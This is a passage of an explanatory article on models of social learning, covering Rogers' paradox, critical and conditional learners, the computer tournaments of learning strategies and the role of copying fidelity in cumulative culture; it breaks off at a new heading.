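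Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, worked out when each order is better. Both types miss the right behaviour only if copying and individual learning both fail, so if each method is equally reliable for both types, they end up right equally often. The order still affects their average payoffs, because each attempt reduces the payoff. Suppose that copying reduces it by 0.02 and works 80% of the time, while individual learning reduces it by 0.2 and works half the time. The critical learner always copies and needs individual learning in one case out of five, for an average reduction of 0.06. The conditional learner always uses individual learning and copies half the time, for an average reduction of 0.21.

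If all wrong behaviours are equally bad, copying first is better whenever

*c* × (chance that copying works) > cost of copying × (chance that individual learning works).

Copying first therefore usually takes less effort, unless copying hardly ever works. But the conditional learner has an advantage when the copied behaviour is wrong but nearly right. In Rendell and colleagues' model, a critical learner who rejects a near miss and then fails at individual learning ends up with a random behaviour, which may be worse than the one it rejected. A conditional learner copies only after its individual attempt fails, so it keeps the near miss.

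### Learning from neighbours

In Rogers' model a copier can copy anyone. Rendell and colleagues instead placed 6,400 simulated individuals on a grid, where each copied one of its eight neighbours and left its offspring next to it. They also made payoffs fall off gradually. With their usual settings, a behaviour one step from the ideal earned half as much.

With a thousand possible states of the environment, keeping everything local made Rogers' result worse. When individual learning greatly reduced the learner's payoff, pure copiers took over almost completely and the average payoff fell well below that of individual learners. Copiers next to an individual learner had up-to-date information and did very well, so they kept displacing individual learners along the border between the two types. Away from the border, copiers surrounded by other copiers had increasingly outdated behaviour. If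 a mutation produced an individual learner among them, its neighbours copied it, got higher payoffs than it did and displaced it.

When Rendell and colleagues made survival depend on payoffs, the population shrank as copying spread, and in some runs it died out. This happened mainly because offspring stayed close to their parents. When copying was local but offspring could settle anywhere, the results were the same as in a well-mixed population.

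Pure copying raised the average payoff when there were only ten possible states and individual learning used up about half the maximum payoff or more. With ten states, a behaviour chosen at random earns 29% of the maximum, compared with almost nothing when there are a thousand. The gain also depended on the young acquiring their parents' behaviour before they moved away. Parents with better behaviour had more offspring, so there was more good behaviour nearby to copy. When Rendell and colleagues gave the young random behaviour instead, the gain disappeared.

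Critical learners solved the problem in a uniform environment, taking over under the conditions Enquist and colleagues had predicted and raising the average payoff. They did less well when neighbouring cells had the same state only 44% of the time, because a neighbour's behaviour was then often wrong for the copier's own location. Conditional learners replaced them over much of the range, and critical learners kept the advantage only where individual learning greatly reduced the learner's payoff. A critical learner needs both recent information and demonstrators who face the same problem it does.

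### Flexible learners

Rogers' individual learners ignore everyone else, even when their own information is poor. Kameda and Nakanishi thought this unrealistic for people. In the simulation in *Does Social/Cultural Learning Increase Human Adaptability?*, every agent saw what three members of the previous generation had done, and could also give up some of its payoff to get noisy evidence about the environment. Agents who got evidence followed it if it was strong enough and otherwise copied. Whether agents sought evidence, how strong it had to be for them to trust it, and how much they tended to follow the majority all evolved.

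In Kameda and Nakanishi's simulations, a population that could copy had a higher average payoff than one that couldn't, at every combination of search cost and rate of change they tested. In one case, evidence was right 66% of the time and searching for it reduced an agent's payoff by 5.4% of the benefit of correct behaviour. All the agents searched in the population without copying, but fewer than 5% did in the population with copying, and those few were enough for it to do better. When the evidence was perfectly accurate, the two populations had the same average payoff. Agents who searched then had no reason to consult others, so they were equivalent to Rogers' individual learners.

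They also tested the idea on 300 students in Japan, who guessed in each of 60 rounds which of two nests a rabbit was in. The rabbit moved in 20% of rounds. A correct guess earned 30 yen, and in one version a search that gave an imperfect clue cost 15 yen. Some students played alone, while others played in groups of six and saw what three members of their group had guessed in the previous round.

Students in groups earned more on average than students playing alone, both when searching was free (1,264 yen against 1,211) and when it cost money (878 against 841). When searching cost money, however, the groups guessed no more accurately. Judging by earnings, they bought about 14 searches each, while students playing alone bought about 18. This version is weak evidence that copying helps people adapt, because a student who never searched and guessed at random could expect 900 yen, more than students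 averaged either in groups or alone. Copying seems to have helped mainly by reducing spending on searches that weren't worth the price. The version with free searches is closer to what the theory describes, since students in groups were right in 42.1 rounds on average, against 40.4 for those playing alone.

### Specialised learners

People rarely face just one problem. In *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners*, Kharratzadeh, Montrey and colleagues (2015) gave their agents two problems that changed independently, and limited attention to divide between them. Agents always solved a problem if they gave it their full attention, and had to guess if they gave it none. They could learn both solutions individually, copy both, or learn one individually and copy the other.

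In one version, agents face two problems, each with five possible solutions, and each problem changes in one generation out of ten. A right solution earns 1, a wrong one earns nothing, and individual learning reduces the payoff by 0.4 per problem. An agent that works on both problems alone earns 0.4 on average, however it divides its attention. If half the population specialises in each problem and copies the solution to the other, a specialist earns 0.6 on its own problem and 0.82 on the copied one, or 1.42 in total. Part of that gap arises because the individual learner loses the full 0.4 on both problems. An agent that worked on one and guessed at the other would earn 0.8, still much less than the specialist's 1.42.

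In Kharratzadeh and colleagues' evolutionary simulations, specialists became more common as the number of possible solutions rose from two to five, mostly replacing agents that learned everything alone. Pure individual learning survived best where problems changed quickly and the payoff lost to learning was small relative to its benefit. Pure copying survived best where problems were stable and that loss was large. Specialisation closely fits Boyd and Richerson's general point, because copying the solution to one problem frees attention for the other and so makes individual learning more accurate.

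### Somebody has to test behaviour against the world

Laland (2004) concluded that a population needs either some members who always learn for themselves or, more realistically, members who all do so some of the time.

The models differ in who does the testing. Critical learners test what they have copied, specialists test solutions to one problem on behalf of those working on another, and in Kameda and Nakanishi's simulation fewer than one agent in twenty could do the testing for the rest. Ladas and colleagues found that copying can raise the average payoff even with Rogers' fixed types, when it is uncertain whether each agent will get the resources it needs to learn. The population then also contained a larger share of individual learners than when resources were guaranteed.

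Behaviour can be tested without a deliberate check. When pure copying succeeded on Rendell and colleagues' grid, it did so partly because parents with poor behaviour left fewer young for others to copy. Demonstrators can also filter out poor behaviour by abandoning whatever has worked badly for them. In a computer tournament of learning strategies, this made copying worthwhile even for learners who did little checking of their own.

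## The computer tournament of learning strategies

The models so far compare a few types of learner that the modellers designed themselves. In *Why Copy Others?* (2010), Rendell, Boyd and colleagues asked other people to design them. Some of the team had also worked on the grid simulation of neighbours copying neighbours. They offered €10,000 for the best strategy for deciding when to copy, when to learn individually and when to stop learning and use what one knows. They modelled the contest on the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s, which revived research on cooperation. They received 104 entries, mostly from academics in many fields. Three came from high-school students, and one of these finished tenth.

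### A hundred behaviours and three moves

Each simulation contained 100 agents and 100 possible behaviours. Most behaviours had low payoffs and a few had very high ones. The organisers drew each payoff from an exponential distribution, squared it, doubled it and rounded it to a whole number, according to Fogarty's doctoral thesis, *From Social Learning to Culture* (2012), which gives the full methods. The payoffs fell mostly between 0 and 50 and averaged about 4. In every round, each behaviour had a probability *u* of getting a new payoff from the same distribution.

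Computer scientists call this kind of problem a restless multi-armed bandit. Each behaviour is like an arm of a slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", and the bandit is restless because the payoffs change. Nobody knows how to calculate the ideal strategy, so the entrants couldn't look it up.

Unlike in Rogers' model, *u* is a chance per round and applies to each behaviour separately. Agents lived for 50 rounds on average, so with *u* = 0.01 a given payoff had about a 40% chance of changing during a typical lifetime.

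Agents knew no behaviours at birth. In each round, an agent's strategy chose one of three moves:

- Innovate was individual learning. The agent discovered one behaviour it didn't know, at random, along with its exact payoff.
- Observe was copying. The agent saw what one or more others had done in the previous round, with an imprecise estimate of the payoff. Under the standard conditions it saw one demonstrator, and 5% of the time it picked up some other behaviour by mistake.
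- Exploit meant performing a known behaviour and receiving its current payoff. No other move earned anything.

Each agent had a 2% chance of dying in each round, and those that died were replaced by the offspring of surviving agents. Agents with a higher average payoff per round of life were more likely to reproduce. Offspring usually inherited their parent's strategy, so successful strategies spread.

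In the first stage, each entry met every other entry in a series of two-way contests, sometimes as the established strategy and sometimes as the invader. An entry's score was its average share of the population over the last 2,500 of 10,000 rounds. Several entries near the cut-off for the final had very similar scores, so the organisers tested the top 24 under further conditions, and two of the original top ten lost their places. The ten finalists then competed all at once in 15,000 simulations. Most of these covered change rates from 0.001 to 0.4, copying errors from 1% to 50%, and between one and 12 demonstrators for each Observe move.

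### The winners learned almost entirely by copying

Scores in the first stage ranged from 0.02 to 0.89. A regression explained about three-quarters of this variation, and one of its two strongest predictors was the share of learning moves that were Observe. Other things equal, an entry that learned only by observing scored 0.43 higher than one that learned only by innovating. The other strong predictor was how consistently agents timed their first Exploit move. Entries that sometimes kept an agent learning for too long before that move did badly.

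The strategy *discountmachine*, by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap of Queen's University in Canada, won both stages. Its agents learned only by observing, except that an agent that found nobody to observe in its first round of life innovated in its second. The runner-up, *intergeneration*, also learned almost entirely by copying, and the entries in fourth and sixth place used Observe for at least 95% of their learning.

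To check that copying was responsible, the organisers rewrote *discountmachine* so that it could only innovate. The rewritten version came last in the final. When the two versions played each other, the original dominated unless the chance of a payoff changing each round reached 50%, at which rate a payoff lasted only two rounds on average.

Rendell and colleagues had not expected this, and the entrants' strategies varied widely in how much they copied, which suggests that most entrants hadn't either. Innovating and observing both took one round, so copying was no quicker. It was also surprisingly wasteful. In the first stage, 53% of Observe moves taught the agent no new behaviour, nearly always because it already knew the one it saw.

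But copying a lot was not enough to win. When Fogarty repeated the regression with only the top 24 entries, the share of learning done by Observe dropped out of the best model. The most important factor was whether an entry adjusted its moves to its own experience. The finalists learned in short bursts, within a round or two of a fall in the population's average payoff, and otherwise exploited what they knew. Entries near the bottom of the table timed their learning much worse.

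### Filtering by demonstrators

Copying succeeded mainly because demonstrators tend to perform the best behaviour they know, so anyone who copies them chooses from behaviours they have already selected. This selection is called filtering, and it happens without the demonstrators trying to help.

Suppose that payoffs follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1. A random innovation is then worth 1 on average. The better of two behaviours is worth 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, and the best of five is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.28. The advantage was greater in the tournament, because squaring the payoffs made the best ones stand out more:

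| Behaviours the demonstrator chooses from | Average payoff of the best, exponential payoffs | Average payoff of the best, squared as in the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 2.28 | 3.34 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 5.06 |

Both columns take the average payoff of a random behaviour as 1 and ignore rounding.

Filtering can also make up for the wasted Observe moves. In the simpler exponential case, if an agent's best behaviour has a payoff of 2, a random innovation has a 14% chance of beating it, and the best of five random behaviours has a 52% chance. Even if 53% of Observe moves show the agent a behaviour it already knows, observing gives it an improvement about 24% of the time.

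Copiers didn't need to know a behaviour's payoff. Fogarty reran part of the final with errors so large that observed payoffs were practically meaningless. *Discountmachine* lost its lead, but the two entries that overtook it also used Observe for more than 95% of their learning.

The tournament paper concludes that copiers may not need to critically evaluate which form of learning to use, as long as demonstrators have chosen the best of at least two behaviours. This conclusion depends partly on the tournament's rules, under which an agent found out the true payoff of a copied behaviour the first time it performed it. A bad copy could therefore waste as little as one round, so every copier had the kind of quick check that critical learners rely on.

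Fogarty describes two tests of copying without filtering. In the first, observers saw a random behaviour from the demonstrator's repertoire other than the one it was performing. The version of *discountmachine* that only innovated then generally won, however often payoffs changed. This test was unnecessarily harsh on copying, because removing the demonstrator's best behaviour leaves a sample that is worse than average. If the demonstrator found five behaviours by innovating, the other four are worth only 0.68 on average. In the second, fairer test, observers could see any behaviour in the repertoire, including the best, but copying still did well only when payoffs hardly ever changed. Its success in the tournament therefore depended on demonstrators having several behaviours to choose from and choosing well.

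### Discounting old information

The top two entries used the same formula to allow for the chance that a payoff had changed since an agent last saw it. If an agent learned *i* rounds ago that a behaviour paid *w*, the expected payoff now is

*w*(1 − *u*)ⁱ + *w*ₑₛₜ(1 − (1 − *u*)ⁱ),

where *w*ₑₛₜ is the agent's estimate of the average payoff of all behaviours. (In Rogers' model, *w* was the baseline payoff.) The first term covers the possibility that nothing has changed since the agent learned the payoff. The second covers the possibility that it has changed, in which case the agent can expect only an average payoff. The agents didn't know *u* and had to estimate it from experience.

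If a behaviour paid 10 five rounds ago and the average behaviour pays 2, its expected payoff now is 6.7 when *u* is 0.1 and 9.6 when *u* is 0.01. An agent that has just seen another behaviour pay 6 should prefer that one once its information about the first is seven rounds old if *u* is 0.1, but only after 69 rounds if *u* is 0.01, which is longer than an average lifetime.

*Discountmachine* also used the change rate to decide whether to learn at all. It compared using its best known behaviour straight away with spending one round observing and then using what it had seen. In either case, it expected the benefit to last until the payoff changed or the agent died. The rule that Fogarty gives simplifies to observing whenever

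best known payoff < (1 − *u*)(1 − 0.02) × average payoff seen when observing,

where 0.02 is the chance of dying in a given round. With *u* = 0.01, an agent observes if its best behaviour is worth less than 97% of what it usually sees others earn. With *u* = 0.4, it waits until its best behaviour is worth less than 59%, because anything it learned would soon be out of date.

*Intergeneration* did more than 60% of its learning in the first third of an agent's life, and did better than *discountmachine* when the environment was stable. *Discountmachine* spread its learning almost evenly over the agent's life, which helped when payoffs changed more often.

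The evidence that discounting won the tournament is weaker than the evidence for filtering. Entries that used their memories to estimate future change had the highest median score in the first stage, but they also differed from other entries in many ways. In the regression on all 104 entries, estimating the change rate had no clear effect of its own. *Discountmachine* also contained a neural network, a small trainable program that helped it choose between learning and exploiting. Removing the network did not change the ranking in the final, although the network helped when payoffs changed often.

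### Successful copiers lowered the average payoff

An entry's score measured how much of the population it took over, not how well that population did. When the organisers ran each finalist alone, those that had placed higher in the tournament generally had lower average payoffs. Some lower-ranked finalists had higher average payoffs alone than the population did when all ten competed.

The organisers call this a parasitic effect. Agents that only copy use the innovators' discoveries without spending any rounds innovating themselves, and as they replace the innovators, the population has fewer discoveries to copy. In Rogers' model, this process only returns the average payoff to its starting level, but in the tournament it could leave the population worse off than if it had kept a strategy that the copiers displaced.

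One result seems to contradict this. Across simulations of the final, average payoffs were slightly higher when agents did more of their learning by copying. But the correlation was only 0.16, so copying accounted for less than 3% of the variation. Among a group of entries that had done badly in the first stage, the correlation was −0.71.

### An equilibrium with too much copying

*Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* (Nakayama, Hisakado and Mori, 2017) analyses a similar problem that is simple enough to solve exactly. One option is good and all the others are worthless. Agents take turns at random. An agent that knows the good option uses it and earns 1, while an agent that doesn't know it either searches alone or tries to copy one that does. From time to time the good option becomes worthless, another becomes good, and everyone has to start again.

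If some agents always search and others always copy, Rogers' paradox returns. Suppose there are ten agents, searching works 30% of the time, and copying works 80% of the time if anyone knows the good option. The good option has roughly a 20% chance of changing in the time agents average one turn each. With eight copiers and two searchers, everyone earns about 0.60 per turn, the same as if all ten always searched.

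The result improves if every agent can do both. An agent then benefits from copying when others know the good option, but can still find it when nobody does. Nakayama and colleagues derived the Nash equilibrium, the level of copying at which no agent can do better by changing its own behaviour, and compared it with the level that gives the group the highest average payoff. Their formulas give these results for the example, and for a group of 100 agents like the one in the tournament:

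| | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff if everyone always searches | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chance of copying at equilibrium | 71% | 97% |
| Average payoff at equilibrium | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Chance of copying that is best for the group | 48% | 80% |
| Average payoff at that level | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Copying therefore raises the average payoff, but agents copy more than is good for the group. An agent that finds the good option lets everyone else copy it but doesn't share in what they gain, so each agent searches too little. In a larger group, someone else is more likely to search, so agents copy even more and the group misses out on more of the possible gain.

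Nakayama and colleagues regard the equilibrium as a solution to Rogers' paradox, in that copying leaves everyone better off than individual learning alone. But this depends on perfect filtering, meaning that a copier in the model may learn nothing, but it never picks up a worthless option.

### Where the new behaviours came from

A population in which everyone copies should eventually run out of new behaviours. In the tournament, copying errors were an additional source of them, because an agent that made an error learned a random behaviour instead of the one it observed. The agent recorded the demonstrator's payoff for this random behaviour and found out the true payoff if it tried the behaviour. With an error rate of 5%, one Observe move in 20 worked as an accidental innovation.

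When the organisers removed these errors, payoffs in populations made up entirely of the most extreme copiers fell by at least three quarters. The sixth-placed entry, *dynamicAspirationLevel*, was unaffected even though it had used Observe for 99.5% of its learning in the final, so very little deliberate innovation was enough. *Discountmachine* and *intergeneration* still finished first and second in a final without errors, because the other entries innovated for them. But the small positive correlation between copying and average payoffs became negative, at −0.30.

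Carr, Raboin and colleagues (2012), in *Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of an Evolutionary Social-Learning Game*, give an example of how copiers can get stuck with a poor behaviour. Their agents copy once at the start of life, or innovate if there is nobody to copy, and never learn again. All of them perform a behaviour with a payoff of 9. Its payoff then falls to 1, while another behaviour's payoff has risen to 8. None of the agents knows about the better behaviour, and every newborn copies its elders. The population can recover only if all the agents die at once, leaving the next newborn with nobody to copy.

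Copying can preserve knowledge as well as hold a population back. In *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011) used the tournament's finalists to compare the behaviours a population knew with those it performed. They counted a behaviour as known if at least one agent had it in its repertoire, and as performed if at least one agent was using it.

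When copying made up more than about 70% of learning, populations generally knew nearly all of the 100 behaviours, but most agents performed only one or two. Knowledge could last for tens of generations or more, because agents passed it on before they died. The behaviours agents performed changed much faster, because agents with successful strategies quickly dropped any behaviour whose payoff fell and could switch to others they knew. In Rogers' model, an agent has only one behaviour, so it has nothing to switch to.

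These patterns are correlations from simulations in which several conditions varied at once. To test whether copying caused them, Rendell and colleagues also ran simulations with a single strategy and 10,000 possible behaviours. More copying could still increase what the population knew, but only up to a point. When agents learned only by copying and made no errors, the population's knowledge fell to almost nothing.

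Rendell and colleagues compare the results with human societies, where fashions come and go while knowledge can last for thousands of years. The comparison is loose because agents in the tournament never forgot a behaviour and could perform it perfectly without practice. The simulations therefore probably exaggerate how well a population keeps knowledge it rarely uses.

### How far the result depends on the rules

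Some of the rules put copying at a disadvantage. Copying took as long as innovating, but it gave information that was a round older and contained errors, whereas Innovate gave exact information. In real life, trying something once often gives only a rough idea of how good it is. Copying won despite these rules, which makes the result more convincing.

Other rules helped copying, especially the rule that Innovate revealed one behaviour at random. Someone looking for a better fishing bait would probably compare several and keep the best. Yoshida, Hisakado and Mori (2015) examined what happens if innovators can do this in *Interactive Restless Multi-armed Bandit Game and Swarm Intelligence Effect*. They calculated the best strategies for a player who competes with 120 simulated agents and knows how the game works. The option Innovate revealed was worth about 1.7 on average if it was chosen at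 random, and about 9.6 if it was the best of ten.

Copying was better than individual learning when innovators could compare only a few options and payoffs changed slowly, but worse when they could compare many and payoffs changed quickly, partly because copied information was a round older. At the highest change rates, players did about as well if they stopped learning after the first three rounds. When Yoshida and colleagues had 67 people play the game, the participants did better than the best strategy that never copied only under conditions where the calculations strongly favoured copying.

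The tournament therefore shows that copying people who have already chosen among several options is better than trying one option at random. It doesn't show that copying is better than individual learning whenever both take the same time.

The rule for reproduction also mattered because, as Carr and colleagues point out, an agent's chance of reproducing depended on its average payoff per round of life, not its total payoff. An agent that earns nothing in its first round and 10 in its second averages 5 per round, the same as one that earns nothing for nine rounds and 50 in its tenth. The rule therefore encouraged agents to start exploiting early, and copying is a quick way to find something reasonably good.

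Carr and colleagues also used a computer search to find strategies that are close to the best possible when everyone else uses the same strategy. Like the tournament's finalists, these strategies exploited most of the time. But they switched quickly to innovation after a large change in payoffs, and under some conditions they innovated more often than they observed. *Meta-control of social learning strategies* (2021) supports a similar conclusion, though less directly. It found that in changing bandit problems, individual learning, copying the most successful agent and copying the majority were each not good enough alone, and it proposes a strategy that switches between them according to how uncertain the agent is.

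Agents in the tournament couldn't tell whom they were observing, so they couldn't seek out successful demonstrators or avoid unreliable ones. The only filtering came from the demonstrators' choices of which behaviours to perform. Rendell and colleagues caution that other strategies might win if agents could recognise one another. Demonstrators also couldn't hide what they knew, and a behaviour's payoff didn't depend on how many agents used it. Copying might be less reliable where people compete for the same fish or customers and have reason to mislead one another.

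An agent could discover any of the 100 behaviours by chance in a single Innovate move, but it couldn't improve the ones it knew. The tournament could therefore test whether copying helps agents find good behaviours, but not whether it helps them build better ones over generations. A second tournament added a way to refine known behaviours.

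## Accurate copying and innovation

In the first tournament, an agent acquired a whole behaviour in one move. But many human skills, such as making a bow, are long procedures, and a learner can go wrong at any step. If a learner copies each of 20 steps correctly with probability 0.99, the learner gets the whole procedure right 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 0.95 per step, this falls to 36%. If five learners each copy from the one before, the chance that the procedure is still intact at the end is 37% at 0.99 per step and 0.6% at 0.95.

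Several learners per demonstrator can offset the loss. If five people copy the same expert, each with a 0.95 probability of copying any given step correctly, there is an 89% chance that at least one gets all 20 steps right, and on average 1.8 do. The procedure can spread as long as each person who knows it produces more than one intact copy on average.

### How many demonstrators a learner needs

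In a population of constant size, an expert can have several learners only if learners watch several demonstrators each. Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, worked out how many they need. Suppose that a share *x* of one generation knows a skill, that each learner watches *n* random demonstrators, and that copying someone who has the skill works with probability *q*. The share of the next generation that knows it is

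1 − (1 − *qx*)ⁿ.

With one demonstrator each, this is just *qx*, so the skill becomes rarer every generation unless copying is perfect. With several, it can last if *q* × *n* is greater than 1. For the 20-step procedure, the long-run shares are:

| Demonstrators per learner | Share who know the procedure, 0.95 per step | Share who know it, 0.99 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 95% |
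| 3 | 20% | 99% |
| 5 | 83% | nearly 100% |

These figures assume that each attempt succeeds or fails as a whole. A learner who can compare demonstrators step by step does much better. If three experts all know the procedure and the learner keeps the version of each step that appears in at least two copies, accuracy per step rises from 0.95 to about 0.993, and the learner gets the whole procedure right 86% of the time.

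Individual learning can help a little to maintain a skill that passes only from parent to child. With *q* = 0.9, 90% of the population can have the skill only if 47% of those who fail to copy it discover it for themselves. Nearly half the population would then have it even if nobody copied. Enquist and colleagues therefore doubt that animals could maintain difficult traditions by learning only from their mothers. They accept that a long human apprenticeship may come close to perfect copying. If *q* were 0.999, the share of people with a skill would take almost 700 generations to fall by half, and the skill might well be obsolete by then.

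### Fidelity and cumulative culture

Cumulative culture is improvement over generations beyond what an individual could invent alone. Many researchers think it depends on copying fidelity, the accuracy with which a behaviour passes from one learner to the next. Lewis and Laland (2012) tested this in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* by simulating whole cultures instead of individual learners. Each culture began with two simple traits out of a possible ten. At each of 5,000 events, the culture invented another simple trait, combined two traits, modified one or lost one. It tended to lose its less useful traits first. Lewis and Laland used the rate of loss to represent fidelity, since accurately copied traits last longer.

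The loss rate explained 75% of the variation in how rich and complex the cultures became. Combination explained 30%, modification 10%, and invention had no significant effect. The percentages overlap because the four probabilities had to add up to one, so changing one changed the others. Culture became cumulative only when losses made up at most half of all events, with a large jump between 50% and 40%.

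This threshold is partly arithmetic. Three of the four events add a trait and the fourth removes one, so a culture tends to grow when losses are less than half of the total. Lewis and Laland also varied the four rates independently, and the strongest effects still involved loss. But the model shows only that a culture has to keep its traits. Accurate copying is one of several ways to do that, and a larger population is another. Invention matters little in the model partly because nobody in it can invent a complex trait from scratch.

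*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018) reports a copying-fidelity threshold in a different kind of simulation, where brain size and learning evolve together. If social learning was already widespread at the start, it flourished under a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeded 0.85. If the population began with mostly individual learners, which is more plausible, the threshold was close to 1, though assumptions unfavourable to social learning may have made it too high.

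### Inferring a belief or receiving it

A learner who sees only the results of someone's knowledge has to infer the knowledge itself. Montrey and Shultz (2020), in *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning*, modelled this with Bayesian inference, in which a learner combines new evidence with what it already expects. Suppose the best spear is 2 metres long but novices expect 1 metre to be about right. A novice who sees 2-metre spears and gives them the same weight as its expectation will settle on 1.5 metres. A second novice who learns the same way from the first one's spears will settle on 1.25, and a third, learning from the second, on about 1.13.

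Watching more spears being made reduces the loss, but each additional spear adds less information than the last and takes time, so a learner does best to stop before the loss reaches zero. In Montrey and Shultz's model, knowledge therefore doesn't accumulate through inference, even when learners combine it with individual learning. The population reaches a steady state in which it repeatedly loses and rediscovers knowledge.

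With direct transmission, the learner adopts the demonstrator's estimate itself, perhaps because the demonstrator explains it or the learner accurately imitates how the spear is made. The estimate stays at 2 metres, and if someone improves it by trial and error, the next generation starts from the improved estimate.

Montrey and Shultz also asked when each kind of learning would evolve. Inference is most likely to evolve when individual learning carries a large fitness penalty and is rare. Direct transmission does best when that penalty is small and individual learning is common, because there is then more knowledge worth preserving. If the ability to transmit directly has its own fixed penalty, such as from extra brain tissue, it also needs complex traits to be worthwhile. For example, if the ability reduces fitness by 10 units and adds back 2 for each element of a skill, it is worth having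 only for skills with more than five elements. These conditions may explain why many animals copy but few, if any, have much cumulative culture.

The model assumes that direct transmission is virtually error-free, so its ability to preserve knowledge is more an assumption than a finding. The best spear also never changes in the model, so accurately copied knowledge can't go out of date.

### Most changes make things worse

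A drawback of perfect copying is that it introduces no new behaviours. Copying errors produced some in the first tournament, but an accidental change to a procedure that already works is more likely to damage it than improve it.

Suppose that one change in ten adds 5% to a procedure's value, four in ten halve it, and the rest do nothing. The average effect of a change is

0.1 × 5% − 0.4 × 50% = −19.5%.

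After ten such changes, the procedure has on average 11% of its original value. If people can see which changes have failed and undo them, the average attempt raises the value by 0.5%, and 100 attempts raise it by about 65%. The value of innovation therefore depends on whether people can test a change and undo it.

With these numbers, the losses outweigh the gains if more than one harmful change in 40 gets through the test. Testing itself also causes losses. If a single use reveals whether a change works, that use loses 19.5% on average and each later use gains 0.5%, so the attempt breaks even only after 40 uses. One person may not use the procedure that often, but 40 people who copy the result can together recover the loss by using it once each. Accurate copying thus makes experiments more valuable to the group, although the person who experiments still bears the loss.

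Copiers can do some of the testing themselves by choosing what works best. According to *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (2026), this gradually filters out poor solutions when payoffs are immediate and accurate, but improvement is slower when payoffs are noisy or delayed. A fisherman can judge a new net within days, but the harm from a change in diet may take years to show.

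### Remembering what used to work

People can return to an earlier behaviour only if somebody still knows it. In *Memory, innovation and vertical learning*, Ammar, Fogarty and Kandler (2025) examined whether learning from parents helps preserve such knowledge. They simulated 200 agents in an environment that switched between two states. Each agent could remember up to 500 behaviours, each useful in only one state, and could forget them. In one version newborns knew nothing, and in the other they inherited everything their parent knew.

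Inheriting the parent's knowledge lowered average payoffs when the environment changed more often than about twice per generation. It raised them when changes were less frequent, because families preserved behaviours suited to the environment's other state and could use them when that state returned. The benefit was greatest at intermediate rates of change and when innovation usually failed. If changes were very rare, agents forgot the unused behaviours before they needed them again.

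When changes were frequent, agents inherited large collections that included many poor behaviours. They didn't always choose the best one, because the chance of choosing a behaviour was proportional to its value. An agent that knows one behaviour worth 0.9 and nine worth 0.4 each will choose the best one only 20% of the time. If the other nine are worth 0.01 each, it will do so 91% of the time.

Ammar and colleagues found that mediocre innovations did more harm than complete failures, which agents recognised and ignored. This fits the example above, where a change does lasting damage only if nobody notices that it has failed. But the result depends on how agents choose, since inheriting a large collection of behaviours did less harm when agents were better at picking the best one.

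### The price of credulity

Testing is difficult when learners don't understand what they are copying. *Understanding Human Culture* (Miu, 2017) summarises Boyd and Richerson's argument that populations accumulate useful knowledge partly because people copy technologies and norms that they don't understand and cannot evaluate. This willingness to copy also lets in useless and harmful practices, but people who copy too little miss useful knowledge.

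Suppose 16 of the 20 steps in a procedure are necessary and four are useless. A credulous learner copies all 20 and wastes some effort on the four. A sceptical learner drops every step that seems pointless, which removes the four useless steps but also removes each necessary step with a probability of 5%. The sceptic ends up with an incomplete procedure 56% of the time. Credulity is the better policy if the useless steps take little effort and a missing step ruins the result, but it is the worse policy if one of the four is poisonous.

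Credulity benefits people in the case of the Fijian food taboos, but the argument doesn't imply that people should believe everything. A learner who can test whether a step is necessary with little effort or risk doesn't need to take it on trust.

### A tournament with improvements

The second tournament tested what happens when agents can improve the behaviours they know. Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024) report in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* that it attracted 51 entries and offered €25,000 in prizes. It kept the 100 behaviours and the moves Innovate, Observe and Exploit. One part of the contest added a fourth move, Refine, which let an agent use a round to improve a known behaviour by one level. In the first stage, a behaviour could be refined up to level 100, though agents lived only 50 rounds on average.

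Anyone who copied a refined behaviour received all its refinements, and these kept their value when the behaviour's basic payoff changed. Each refinement added 5% less than the one before. For a behaviour with a basic payoff of 10, the first refinement added about 10 per round, so it quickly made up for the payoff lost while refining. After 60 refinements, the behaviour yielded about 200 per round, and another refinement added less than 0.5. An agent with 50 rounds left would therefore lose 200 by refining again and gain only about 23.

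Even the early refinements often didn't benefit the entry that made them, because rivals could copy the result without giving up rounds to produce it. Miu and colleagues call this the refinement paradox. Everyone is better off where earlier agents have refined behaviours, but refining doesn't generally benefit the individual that does it. Populations still reached the maximum level in 60% of the first-stage simulations. The best four entries all used Refine, but only under restricted conditions. One successful entry, *modes*, refined only when its agents were old and had few rounds left to lose.

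Cownden and Lillicrap, who had won the first tournament, won again with *farsightpolymorph*, which stopped refining behaviours when it estimated that they were already highly refined. A simple strategy that observed once and then exploited what it had seen for the rest of its life did badly when behaviours were unrefined, but it could displace sophisticated refiners once refinement levels were high.

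Refinement also reduced diversity. Miu found that populations in the first stage used only three or four behaviours at a time, although their members knew around 40 between them. Among the ten best entries, populations quickly settled on one or two behaviours. The effect was strongest when behaviours could be refined further than one agent could manage in a lifetime, because an agent starting again with a new behaviour couldn't catch up. Agents could produce this apparent conformity just by copying successful behaviours, without preferring common ones.

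In the tournament, agents refined behaviours more when copying was less reliable, and behaviours reached higher levels. Miu explains that agents could improve behaviours themselves instead of copying improved ones. This finding conflicts with the fidelity models less than it seems to, because the tournament varied how often copying worked but not how accurate it was. A failed Observe move taught the agent nothing, so agents never passed on damaged versions.

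Miu and colleagues suggest that people may have created a world in which blind copying is a good policy. That depends on two generous assumptions in the tournament, that every refinement was an improvement and that environmental change never destroyed the value of refinements. Human societies are also far more diverse than these populations. Miu and colleagues point out that agents could not combine different behaviours, and that populations stayed more diverse in another part of the contest, where agents migrated between places with different payoffs.

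### The dispute over fidelity

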